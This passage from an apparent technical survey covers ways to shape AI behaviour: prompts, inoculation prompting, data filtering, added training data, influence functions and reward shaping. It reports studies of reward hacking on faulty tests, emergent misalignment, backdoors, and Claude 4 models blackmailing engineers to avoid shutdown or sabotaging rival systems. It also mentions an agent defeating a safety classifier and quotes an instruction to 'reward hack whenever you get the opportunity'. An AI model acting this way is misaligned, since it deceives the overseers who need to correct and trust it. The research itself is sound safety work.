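| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 0.0 | −8.9 |
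| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.8% | 0.0 | −6.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 49.4% | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 19.7% | −0.6 | −0.9 |

The two GPT-5.6 models never reached the limit even without the exit, so the exit had less to improve. The Qwen models rarely reached the limit either, because they usually submitted their work and marked it as unverified.

Every model could already end the task honestly in that way, so the new tool made little newly possible. Much of its effect probably came from the accompanying instructions, which presented stopping as acceptable. The same is true of *ImpossibleBench*, where the prompt already included an instruction to stop at a faulty test. In practice, an added option nearly always comes with a biased input, because a language model has to read about a tool before it can use it.

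Exits can also lead a model to give up on tasks it could have finished. When the fault was temporary and would have cleared after two failed attempts, GPT-5.6 Terra sometimes handed over the task with nothing done. Its success on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

For Qwen3-Coder 30B, which mostly ignored the exit, Chen and colleagues wrote a program that monitors the error messages and inserts a reminder when they show the agent is stuck. On a fresh set of tasks, the reminder raised the share of blocked runs in which the agent asked for help from 16.3% to 42.5%. Each accepted request triggered a repair of the environment, and the share of bugs eventually fixed rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. This is closed-loop control through the input, in which the program responds to how the run is going and does not inspect the weights.

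### Examples in the prompt

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token from all the text so far, so anything earlier in the text can change the output. In-context learning uses this by putting examples of a task in the prompt. After the lines "sea: mer" and "dog: chien", a model given "house:" will probably continue with "maison". The examples don't change the model's weights, and a model trained on no French could not have done this from two examples. A system prompt works the same way, with instructions instead of examples.

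Examples can also spread bad behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, or earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Coding agents received tasks with a faulty test, as in *ImpossibleBench*, and could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Adding one cheat marked "accepted" to the record raised cheating from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Resistance does not depend only on the developer, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

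Vaid also tested whether the effect lasts. In the same conversation, agents received a second problem whose record was empty. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect depended on having the earlier conversation in context.

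### Which outputs a prompt can reach

How far can a prompt push a model whose weights are fixed? Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, put this question in the language of control theory. Let *x*₀ be a piece of text that the controller can't change, and let *u* be a prompt of at most *k* tokens placed in front of it. An output *y* is reachable if some such prompt makes the model produce it:

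*R*ₖ(*x*₀) = { *y* : some *u* with |*u*| ≤ *k* makes the model output *y* after *u* + *x*₀ }

The model always outputs its most probable token here, so its output is not random. A model is *k*-ε controllable on a dataset of texts and target outputs if at least a fraction 1 − ε of the targets can be reached with *k* tokens.

Bhargava and colleagues searched for such prompts on three models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, using snippets of Wikipedia as the fixed text and a single token as the target. With up to ten prompt tokens, they could reach the token that came next in the article at least 97% of the time. They could reach the 75 tokens that the model ranked most likely at least 85% of the time. On Falcon-7b, they could reach 46% of targets drawn evenly from the whole ranking. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with four prompt tokens or fewer, and a reachable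 token's original rank was a poor predictor of how long a prompt it needed. These percentages are lower bounds, because a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists.

They also proved a limit in the other direction for a single attention layer, the part of a language model where tokens exchange information. The output that the layer produces from the fixed text alone may have a part that points away from the desired output, and the prompt has to cancel that part. If the part's size is more than *k*γ for any token of the fixed text, no prompt of *k* tokens can succeed. γ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the maximum size of the token vectors. For example, if the unwanted part has size 3 and γ is 0.5, the theorem rules out every prompt of five tokens or fewer, but six may not be enough either.

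Reachability guarantees only that some prompt works for these particular weights, which is less than a prompt writer needs. A state-blind prompt must work whatever the weights are, which is a far stronger condition. For prompts of four tokens or more, Bhargava and colleagues found the right one with a search that uses the model's gradients. This search requires access to the weights, but nobody has to interpret them. Most prompt writers lack both the gradients and the patience for such a search, so they use ordinary sentences.

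### How reliable ordinary prompts are

Rewording the prompt is sometimes enough to change a model's behavior. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts, all of which prohibited changes to the tests. The loosest asked for code that met the specification and passed all the tests. The strictest told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test, and not to tailor its code to the tests. Switching from the loosest to the strictest cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, and o3's from over 85% to 33%. None of the prompts significantly changed performance on the original tasks. On the longer SWE-bench tasks, a similar switch only cut GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

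A single added sentence can still change how newer models behave. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, ran Anthropic's 5.5 generation on the LiveCodeBench part of *ImpossibleBench*. On the one-off tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated 43% of the time, Opus 5.5 5.6% and Haiku 5.5 3.3%. Ghosh then repeated 60 of the tasks with one sentence added to Sonnet's system prompt. Sonnet's cheating fell from 22 times to 8 when it was told that an AI would review the transcript, to 6 with "This session is recorded", and to 1 with a plain instruction not to special-case the tests. Its success on solvable tasks did not change. The review notice took Haiku only from 2 cheats to 1, because Haiku rarely cheated to begin with.

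A sentence can also do harm, even when it reads like harmless information about the procedure. In Vaid's experiments, agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when the instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Agents in teams, with an empty record and without that sentence, cheated in 4 of 68.

The same request can even have opposite effects on two models. According to *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, a prompt against hacking lowered that model's hacking rate on impossible computer-use tasks from 13.3% to 3.8%, but raised the earlier Claude Opus 4.6's rate from 24.0% to 31.6%. On impossible coding problems, the prompt reduced hacking by both models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, also warns in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that the exact wording of task instructions can affect how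 often a model cheats. A developer who wants to rely on a prompt therefore has to test it on the model and kind of task it is meant for.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting biases the input during training to stop a model from picking up an unwanted trait from its training data. Suppose an engineer has example solutions to coding problems, but many of them are hacks that pass only the visible tests. The engineer adds an instruction asking for such hacks to every training prompt, leaves the solutions unchanged, and fine-tunes the model as usual. When the model is deployed, the engineer leaves the instruction out or replaces it with a request for the opposite.

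A simplified calculation shows why this might work. Suppose a single score *z* inside the model sets the probability *p* that an answer shows the trait, with *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training on an answer that shows the trait has loss −ln *p*, whose slope with respect to *z* is *p* − 1. If the model would show the trait only 2% of the time, the slope is −0.98, so training strongly raises the score. If the instruction has already raised *p* to 90%, the slope is −0.10, and the effect on the score is about a tenth as strong. Because *p* depends on the model's current weights, an instruction that protects one model may not protect another.

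Tan and colleagues, who introduced the idea in their experiment with Spanish and capital letters, also tried it on data where the traits appear in separate examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data where half the answers were in Spanish and half in French, and the model then answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before only the Spanish answers, the resulting model reliably answered in French.

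The more practical tests concerned emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as insecure code, also becomes hostile or deceptive on unrelated subjects. Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this for three datasets, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. The method worked even for a dataset of harmless answers, which expressed only odd tastes in art and music.

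Tan and colleagues also tested a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour. Telling the model that the assistant was evil only when the prompt contained "an unusual token" largely disabled the backdoor. Telling it only that the assistant was evil worked much less well. The engineer therefore had to know that an unusual token triggered the behaviour, but not which token it was.

Wichers and colleagues tested four kinds of flawed data: hacked code, restaurant reviews that had high scores whenever they mentioned ambiance, mathematics answers that always praised the user's solution, and persuasive but abusive Reddit replies. Inoculation reduced the unwanted trait in all four. With two of the four instructions, the model trained on hacked code solved more problems correctly than it had before training, even though every training example was a hack. The researchers suggest that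 the model still learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions from the hacks.

### Choosing the instruction

Wichers and colleagues tested the rule that instructions which elicit a trait more strongly before training inoculate better against it, by correlating the two effects across the instructions they had tried. The correlations were 0.90 for the reviews, 0.69 for the Reddit replies, and 0.57 for both the mathematics answers and the hacked code (with the model Mixtral). A correlation of 0.57 accounts for about a third of the variation. The samples also included neutral and irrelevant instructions, so part of each correlation simply reflects that irrelevant instructions neither elicit the trait nor inoculate against it.

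The rule is therefore better at eliminating bad instructions than at ranking the rest. In the mathematics setting, every instruction that failed to elicit the trait also failed to inoculate, but three that elicited it strongly also inoculated poorly. Small changes in wording mattered too. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

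None of the instructions made the original Qwen 2 model hack at all, probably because it had not been trained to follow instructions. But all of them inoculated to some degree. Reduced slopes don't easily explain this, because in the calculation above, an instruction that leaves *p* near zero shouldn't protect anything. Perhaps the model learned early in training to connect the hacks with the instruction that described them. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work by Riché and Warncke, who attribute part of the benefit to training with any fixed prompt that is later removed. This can't be the whole effect, because irrelevant instructions did much worse in Wichers and colleagues' tests.

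*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that inoculation prompts often failed to elicit harmful traits, possibly because the models, which were trained to refuse harmful requests, rejected them. The researchers tried ten rephrasings and settled on "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor", which was more effective at eliciting the traits.

Inoculation prompting requires the engineer to identify the unwanted trait before training and to know how the current model responds to the instruction, but not to know where the model stores anything. An instruction chosen for an earlier model needs to be tested again on a new one. Changing what the model believes may not be a substitute for inoculation prompting. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on synthetic documents did not inoculate against the emergent misalignment that comes from reward hacking.

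### Where inoculation fails

The first experiments used fixed example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training examples, so an instruction to hack also increases the number of hacks in them. One instruction used in *Shallow Beliefs* reads in part: "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity." In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models hacked arithmetic puzzles almost 100% of the time when the instruction was present and almost never after it was removed. The method has worked less well in harder cases. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites evidence that it gives only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. The paper also notes that Anthropic used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

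The trait may also remain in the model and appear under certain prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction and found that the models still gave misaligned answers under some harmless system prompts. An evaluation that uses only the default prompt would miss this. Two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues examined also became more likely to show the unwanted behaviour when a user asked for it. Preliminary tests suggested that the protection weakens as training continues.

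*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes leaving the instruction out of some training examples, and reports that this narrows the range of cues that bring the trait back and preserves more desired traits. The examples without the instruction have to be clean, so the engineer must be able to tell good training data from bad.

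## Filtering and adding training data

An engineer who can tell good training examples from bad ones can also filter the data by deleting the bad examples before the model sees them. If the engineer filters before training starts, the weights are still random, so there is no learned state to know about. But the effect of adding or removing examples partway through training also depends on what the model has already learned.

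### How a filter works

Engineers first decide which knowledge or skill the model should not acquire, and which neighbouring knowledge it should keep. Then they label the training text. A large model learns from hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so engineers usually train a small classifier on a labelled sample and use it to label the rest. The labels can apply to whole documents or to single tokens.

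Next, the engineers delete the flagged documents or mask the flagged tokens. The loss on a text adds up the losses on its tokens, and masking drops some of the terms:

*L* = Σ *m*ₜℓₜ

Here ℓₜ measures how badly the model predicted token *t*, and *m*ₜ is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other. A masked token stays in the model's input, but training no longer pushes the model to predict it. A stricter version also replaces each flagged token in the input with a placeholder. The engineers then train the model and test it on the target and everything they wanted to keep.

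Engineers can design the filter before the model exists, but they need a theory of which data produce the capability. If the theory is wrong, they may not find out until the final tests, after they have paid for the training. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a French phrase. A filter that looked for French documents would have missed these English ones.

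### Removing hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. As a proxy for dangerous knowledge, they targeted facts about viruses and laboratory methods that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves.

They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then searched the training data for those terms. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of the terms to need a closer look. The "strong" filter deleted all the others, which made up 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. The "weak" filter did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it passed those documents to a classifier, which kept about half of them. The classifier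 used less than 1% as much computation as training did.

O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard four-choice test of the missing knowledge. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version. The filtered models also showed no apparent loss of general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

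Before any tampering, the filter did about as well as circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its own activations on harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues then tampered with the models, as anyone who downloads an open model can, by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text. The filtered models substantially resisted this tampering for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards were added after training. Even fine-tuning on general Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' scores on the hazardous facts.

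A plausible reason is that the filtered models had little hidden knowledge to recover. An attacker therefore has to teach them the subject, which is still possible with enough data and patience. By contrast, most of the unlearning methods that *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested on hazardous cybersecurity knowledge appear to hide it rather than remove it.

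Filtering training data also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking blocked this, and combining it with filtering gave better protection than either alone, but no defence they tried withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with the abstracts. A company that keeps its weights private could make use of this weakness by giving trusted researchers the filtered model with a searchable collection of the missing papers, and giving everyone else the model without the collection.

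The researchers also tried replacing the removed knowledge with false versions of it, an approach related to the synthetic documents engineers use to implant false facts. This worked no better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect the documents made the models more familiar with biology in general, which helped them guess.

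### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford labelled individual tokens so that they could remove a few unwanted sentences without losing the rest of the document. They could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They got the labels using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into simpler parts, and then trained a classifier that takes little compute to run to reproduce the labels across the whole dataset. Reading the internals of an existing model can therefore help to make a filter, but the engineer doesn't need to read the internals of the model trained on the filtered data.

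One study compared token filtering with document filtering in models with 521 million weights, varying how much text each removed from 3% to 50% of all tokens. When both did the same damage to medical knowledge, token filtering damaged biology knowledge less.

They also measured how the effect changes with size, in models from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. For each filtered model, they calculated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. The largest filtered model had used about 30 times that amount with document filtering, and over 7,000 times with token removal. It scored around chance on two medical exams, and a language model rated its answers to everyday health questions ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's.

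The ratio grew with the size of the model. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the loss on medical text falls with computation *C* as *C*⁻ᵃ for an unfiltered model and more slowly, as *C*⁻ᵇ, for a filtered one. An unfiltered model then matches the filtered one with only *C*ᵇᐟᵃ of computation, so the slowdown is

*C* / *C*ᵇᐟᵃ = *C*¹⁻ᵇᐟᵃ

If *b* is half of *a*, every hundredfold increase in computation makes the slowdown ten times larger. But the filtered model's loss is still falling, so a large enough filtered model could eventually reach any given level of medical skill, even while it falls further behind an unfiltered model of the same size. The absolute level of skill matters more than the ratio to anyone worried about a fixed level of danger, and 1.8 billion weights is very small by current standards.

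Rathi and Radford found that models trained with token filtering generalised better from refusal training than the unfiltered model did. This result contradicts the common worry that a model has to know about a subject to recognise requests it should refuse. They also found that a poor classifier can still work if the engineer sets it to flag more text, although this filters out some harmless tokens and requires extra training.

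### When other data produce the same skill

Hacking skill is harder to filter out than facts about viruses. Those facts come mostly from texts about viruses, whereas someone who understands software well is already partway to breaking it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training data before releasing its weights. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the filter and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

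The filter doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model is still far better at hacking than K3. It kept about 48 of the 57 points that the unfiltered version gained. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from material that the filter let through, presumably general training in programming and in carrying out long tasks.

Timing may also have limited the effect. Maier (2026) says in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the cuts could not remove what K3 had already learned about hacking from its original data. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the first step of training, which is largely why they could ignore the state of the model. An engineer who starts from a trained base has to find out what it can already do.

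### Adding examples of good behaviour

Engineers also add data, usually to teach a model something it does badly. The obvious method is to collect situations in which the model misbehaves and train it on good answers to them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried this on a fault in its Claude 4 models. In tests with fictional scenarios, these models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, or sabotaged a rival system's work to advance their own goals.

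They generated thousands of similar temptations and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on answers in which the assistant did not give in. This barely helped. Writing the answers with an extra instruction about ethics and openness, then removing the instruction before training, worked much better. Those answers made the same choices but gave reasons for them. In the best dataset, it is the user, not the assistant, who faces an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gives advice in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave and why.

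| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar temptations, answers that don't give in | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar temptations, answers that also give reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data also gave the best overall score on a broader automated check for misbehaviour. The data's quality depended heavily on one step, in which Claude reread each answer next to the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped that step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time, almost as often as with no added data.

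Kutasov and colleagues put the instruction "You stop at nothing to achieve your goals" in front of well-behaved answers during training, and this lowered misbehaviour further. The result fits the calculation that explained inoculation prompting, in which an instruction that makes an answer less surprising also makes training on that answer change the weights less. Here the instruction makes the good answer more surprising, so each example changes the weights more.

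They also added documents like those used in pretraining, rather than conversations. Some were about the constitution, and others were stories about AI systems behaving well. Together, these documents lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

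The idea for the documents came from a diagnosis of Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved more when the test gave the AI character a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that where its safety training had gaps, the model fell back on the portrayals of AI characters in its original training data, many of them from science fiction. They had to test this particular model's behaviour to reach the diagnosis, but didn't need to find anything in its weights. They admit that they don't fully understand why the documents work better than conversations with the same content. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating.

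Good principles, even when properly explained, may not spread to everything a model does. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for another Anthropic team almost seven months later, Lindsey (2026) states that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible. Lindsey gives a general judgement about many attempts, while Kutasov and colleagues report the best of the datasets they tried, and their own first attempt clearly generalised poorly. They also describe Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model that Anthropic had trained on temptations like those in the tests. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training included the newer kinds of data. Training on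 similar temptations had made the tests a poorer guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere. An engineer who adds data therefore needs to keep some tests that are very different from that data, and should expect most first attempts to disappoint.

### Traits in unrelated-looking data

So far, the content of the examples has given some clue to their effect, but in *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found a case where it gave none. They told a "teacher" model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted of numbers in the right format, and used them to fine-tune a "student" copy of the same original model. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

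Worse traits passed through in the same way. A teacher misaligned by training on insecure code produced numbers, and the researchers removed those with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining numbers still gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of a set of open-ended questions. No filter for harmful content would have caught these examples, because they contained none.

The effect depends on the student's starting point. When the teacher and student came from different original models, the trait mostly failed to transfer. The exceptions were pairs such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which apparently began from the same weights.

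A short derivation explains why a shared start matters. Let the teacher and student both begin at weights *w*₀, and let training move the teacher a small distance Δ. On any input, the teacher's answers then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ, where *J* is the table of slopes that gives the effect of each weight on each answer. If the student takes a gradient step to imitate those answers, with a squared-error loss, its weights move by η*JᵀJ*Δ. To see whether this is towards the teacher, multiply it by Δ:

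Δ · η*Jᵀ J*Δ = η|*J*Δ|²

A square cannot be negative, so for small enough steps the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from a different point than the teacher, its slopes are different and the two tables no longer combine into a square. The result can then be positive or negative, so the student may move toward the teacher or away from it.

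The learner with two numbers shows both cases. Suppose it answers one kind of question with *abx* and a second kind with *ax*. A teacher starts at *a* = 1 and *b* = 5, and training on the second kind of question raises its *a* to 1.2. Asked the first kind of question with *x* = 1, it now answers 6. A student that also starts at (1, 5) and takes one step towards that answer, with η = 0.01, ends with *a* = 1.05, so it has picked up some of the change without training on the second kind of question. A student that starts at (−1, −5) gives the same answers to the first kind of question, but a step towards the same answer moves its *a* to −1.05, the opposite direction from the teacher's change.

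An engineer can often spot, without reading any weights, the risk that training data will pass on a trait. Good records are enough if they show which model wrote the data and whether it shares an ancestor with the model in training. Finding out whether a particular batch of numbers carries a trait is harder, and the most direct way is to train a copy of the model on it and test the copy.

### Removing data can expose other data

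*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) found that removing some people's personal information from training data can cause a model to reveal other people's, which it had not revealed before. This risk is easy to miss because a model can't memorise an email address that is not in its data, so filtering out personal information seems safe.

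As an invented example, suppose two people called Smith have similar addresses, and a model completes "Contact J. Smith at" with the first address 50% of the time and the second 30% of the time. Someone who always takes the most likely completion sees only the first. If the first Smith asks for their address to be deleted and the company retrains the model without it, the second address may become the most likely completion, even though the second Smith's data have not changed.

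Adding training data can also have side effects. In Borkar and colleagues' experiments, adding more personal information increased the memorisation of other personal information by as much as 7.5 times. Some details that a model saw early in training but did not reproduce at the time became extractable after it later trained on similar-looking details. This accounted for up to a third of the memorisation in their settings. A model that passes a test for leaks partway through training may therefore still leak when training is finished.

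Without knowing the model's state, a company can easily delete one record but will struggle to predict who will be exposed afterwards. If it retrains in response to a deletion request, it should therefore repeat its privacy tests on everyone else.

### Estimating the influence of one example

The direct way to measure a training example's effect on a model is to train the model twice, once with the example and once without. This takes far too much compute for a large model. An influence function estimates this effect from a single trained model.

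Let *w* be the weights that minimise the average loss over *N* examples, and give one of them a little extra weight ε. At the new minimum the slopes must still balance:

∇(average loss) + ε∇*L* = 0

where ∇*L* is the slope of the loss on the chosen example. When ε grows slightly from zero, the weights shift by *dw*/*d*ε, and the first term changes by *H* times that shift. *H* is the Hessian, a table that records how the slope for each weight changes as any weight moves. For the sum to stay at zero, *H*·*dw*/*d*ε + ∇*L* must be zero, so

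*dw*/*d*ε = −*H*⁻¹·∇*L*

Now choose something to measure, *M*, such as how likely the model is to give a harmful answer. Multiplying the shift in the weights by the slope of *M* gives the influence score:

influence on *M* = −∇*M*·*H*⁻¹·∇*L*

Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1/*N*, so the predicted change in *M* is the score multiplied by −1/*N*.

The one-number learner makes this easy to check. Suppose it trains on three lessons, all with *x* = 1 and with answers 1, 2 and 6, until it fits them as well as it can. Its weight settles at the average answer, 3. Let *M* be the weight. For the lesson with answer 6, ∇*L* is 3 − 6 = −3, and both *H* and ∇*M* are 1, so the score is 3. The formula predicts that removing this lesson will lower the weight by 3/3 = 1, to 2, but the weight actually falls to 1.5, the average of 1 and 2. The predicted drop is a third too small because removing one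 lesson in three is not a small change. With a thousand lessons, it would be only 0.1% too small.

Every term in the score uses the current weights, so the score describes the model as it is now. Without *H*⁻¹, the formula gives the effect of one small gradient step. The two-number learner gives the same answers to the first kind of question in the states (1, 5) and (5, 1). But with this simpler formula, the influence of the lesson (1, 2) on *a*, and therefore on the second kind of answer, is −15 in the first state and −3 in the second. An engineer who ranks training examples by their influence on one model can't assume the same ranking for another.

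For a model with 6.9 billion weights, *H* would have about 48 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. In large networks, the loss is also almost flat in many directions, which makes *H* impossible to invert unless they add a small constant, known as damping. And once a network fits an example almost perfectly, ∇*L* is close to zero, so the damped score is too, even if the network learned a fact only from that example. Barez and colleagues cover several alternatives, including TracIn, which uses the course of training as well as its end point.

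Koh and Liang (2017), who brought the method to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, compared its estimates with the results of actual retraining. The two matched closely for a linear classifier of handwritten digits, and for a small neural network the correlation was 0.86. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021) found in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones.

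*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation. In neural networks, an example's influence score poorly predicts what would happen if someone retrained the model from scratch without that example, which is usually what someone filtering data needs to know. The score is much better at predicting what would happen if someone adjusted the current model to fit the example worse, while keeping its weights and its other answers close to where they are.

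The scores are still useful for finding candidates. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, computed them for language models with up to 52 billion weights. Influence varied a great deal between neighbouring tokens in a single document, which Rathi and Radford took as a reason to filter tokens rather than documents. Engineers can also flag suspicious examples with persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as flattery. Both methods depend on the internals of a particular model, so the list of data to remove may need revising when the model changes.

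## Changing rewards and overriding actions

An engineer can alter what a reinforcement learning system learns by changing its rewards or interfering with its actions, since there is no finished dataset to filter.

The system is called an agent, and the situation it is in, such as a robot's position in a building, is called a state. This is a state of the environment, not the agent's learned state. The agent takes an action, which leads to a new state and a reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, which may involve chance. Training looks for a policy with a high return, the sum of all rewards with later ones counting for less:

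return = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives one step late adds 9 to the return.

### An overseer outside the agent

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a framework in which a person guides an agent through a program that sits between the agent and its environment. The person can use the program to change the states the agent observes, the actions that reach the environment, or the rewards that come back. The framework treats the agent as a black box, so the person's advice can't rely on knowing its algorithm, settings or existing knowledge. One program can therefore serve any agent, but the person can't choose the most informative advice.

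Action pruning is one use of such a program. In a small grid world, reaching the goal earns +1 and falling into lava earns −200. When the agent tries to step into the lava, the program blocks the action, leaves the agent where it is and gives it a reward of −200 or lower. The agent gets no signal that a person intervened, but the bad reward makes it less likely to try that step again. Because the program blocks every such step, the agent would stay out of the lava even if it learned nothing from the reward.

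The person has to know which actions to block. Suppose they can estimate each action's value, meaning the return from taking it and then acting as well as possible, to within β. The program blocks every action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate in that state. It never blocks the best action, because that action's estimate is at most β below its true value, and no other estimate is more than β above that value. Any action that isn't blocked is at most 4β worse than the best. For example, if β = 1, a best action worth 10 might have an estimate of 9, and an action worth 6 might have an estimate of 7, which is just high enough to be allowed.

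Abel and colleagues also state the 4β limit for the agent's whole policy, but their proof covers only a single mistake followed by optimal actions. An agent that loses 4 at every step loses 4 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × 4 + … = 40 in total. The limit for a whole policy is therefore 4β/(1 − γ), which is ten times larger in this case.

One test of pruning used a simplified version of the video game Pong in which moving the paddle too fast earned a large penalty. A program standing in for the human blocked those moves. After 400,000 actions, an unassisted agent had learned to avoid high speeds and scored nearly as well as the assisted one, but its total return over those actions was about five times worse. In a second test, an agent drove a simulated taxi, and the program stopped it from dropping its passenger anywhere except the destination. Pruning improved the performance of two quite different learning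 algorithms on this task, one of them dramatically.

In a small environment, the program can store each blocked action, and the person can stop watching once the list is complete. Larger environments need a classifier that learns from the person's decisions which actions to block. This is less secure, because the agent's behaviour changes as it learns and the classifier meets cases unlike those it trained on. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) mentions an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated such a classifier. Some dangers also have to be spotted early, since blocking the last action before a crash works for a slow car but not for a fast one.

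### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Extra rewards can speed up learning, but they can also change which policy is best. Suppose an agent starts in state A, can move to B and back, and earns 10 for moving from B to the goal C, where the task ends. To encourage progress, an engineer adds a bonus of 2.2 for every move from A to B. The agent can now earn more by shuttling between A and B forever than by reaching the goal. In the bicycle example from Bignold and colleagues, the bonus for riding towards a target would have the same weakness if there were no penalty for riding away.

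Abel and colleagues credit the standard solution, potential-based shaping, to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. The engineer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and adds this to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*:

*F* = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

Let the potentials be 5 for A, 8 for B and 0 for C. Moving from A to B then earns an extra 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2, as before. But moving back from B to A costs 3.5, and the final move from B to C costs 8. On the direct route, the extra rewards add up to

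[0.9Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + 0.9[0.9Φ(C) − Φ(B)] = 0.81Φ(C) − Φ(A) = −5

The potential of B appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. On a longer route, every state between the first and the last cancels in the same way, which is why mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After *T* steps, only γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state) remains. If the potential is zero wherever the task ends, the first term vanishes. If the task never ends, discounting shrinks that term to nothing. Either way, shaping lowers the return of every route from A by exactly 5:

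| Route | Original return | With a fixed bonus of 2.2 | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 9 | 11.2 | 4 |
| Wait once in A, then B, C | 8.1 | 10.1 | 3.1 |
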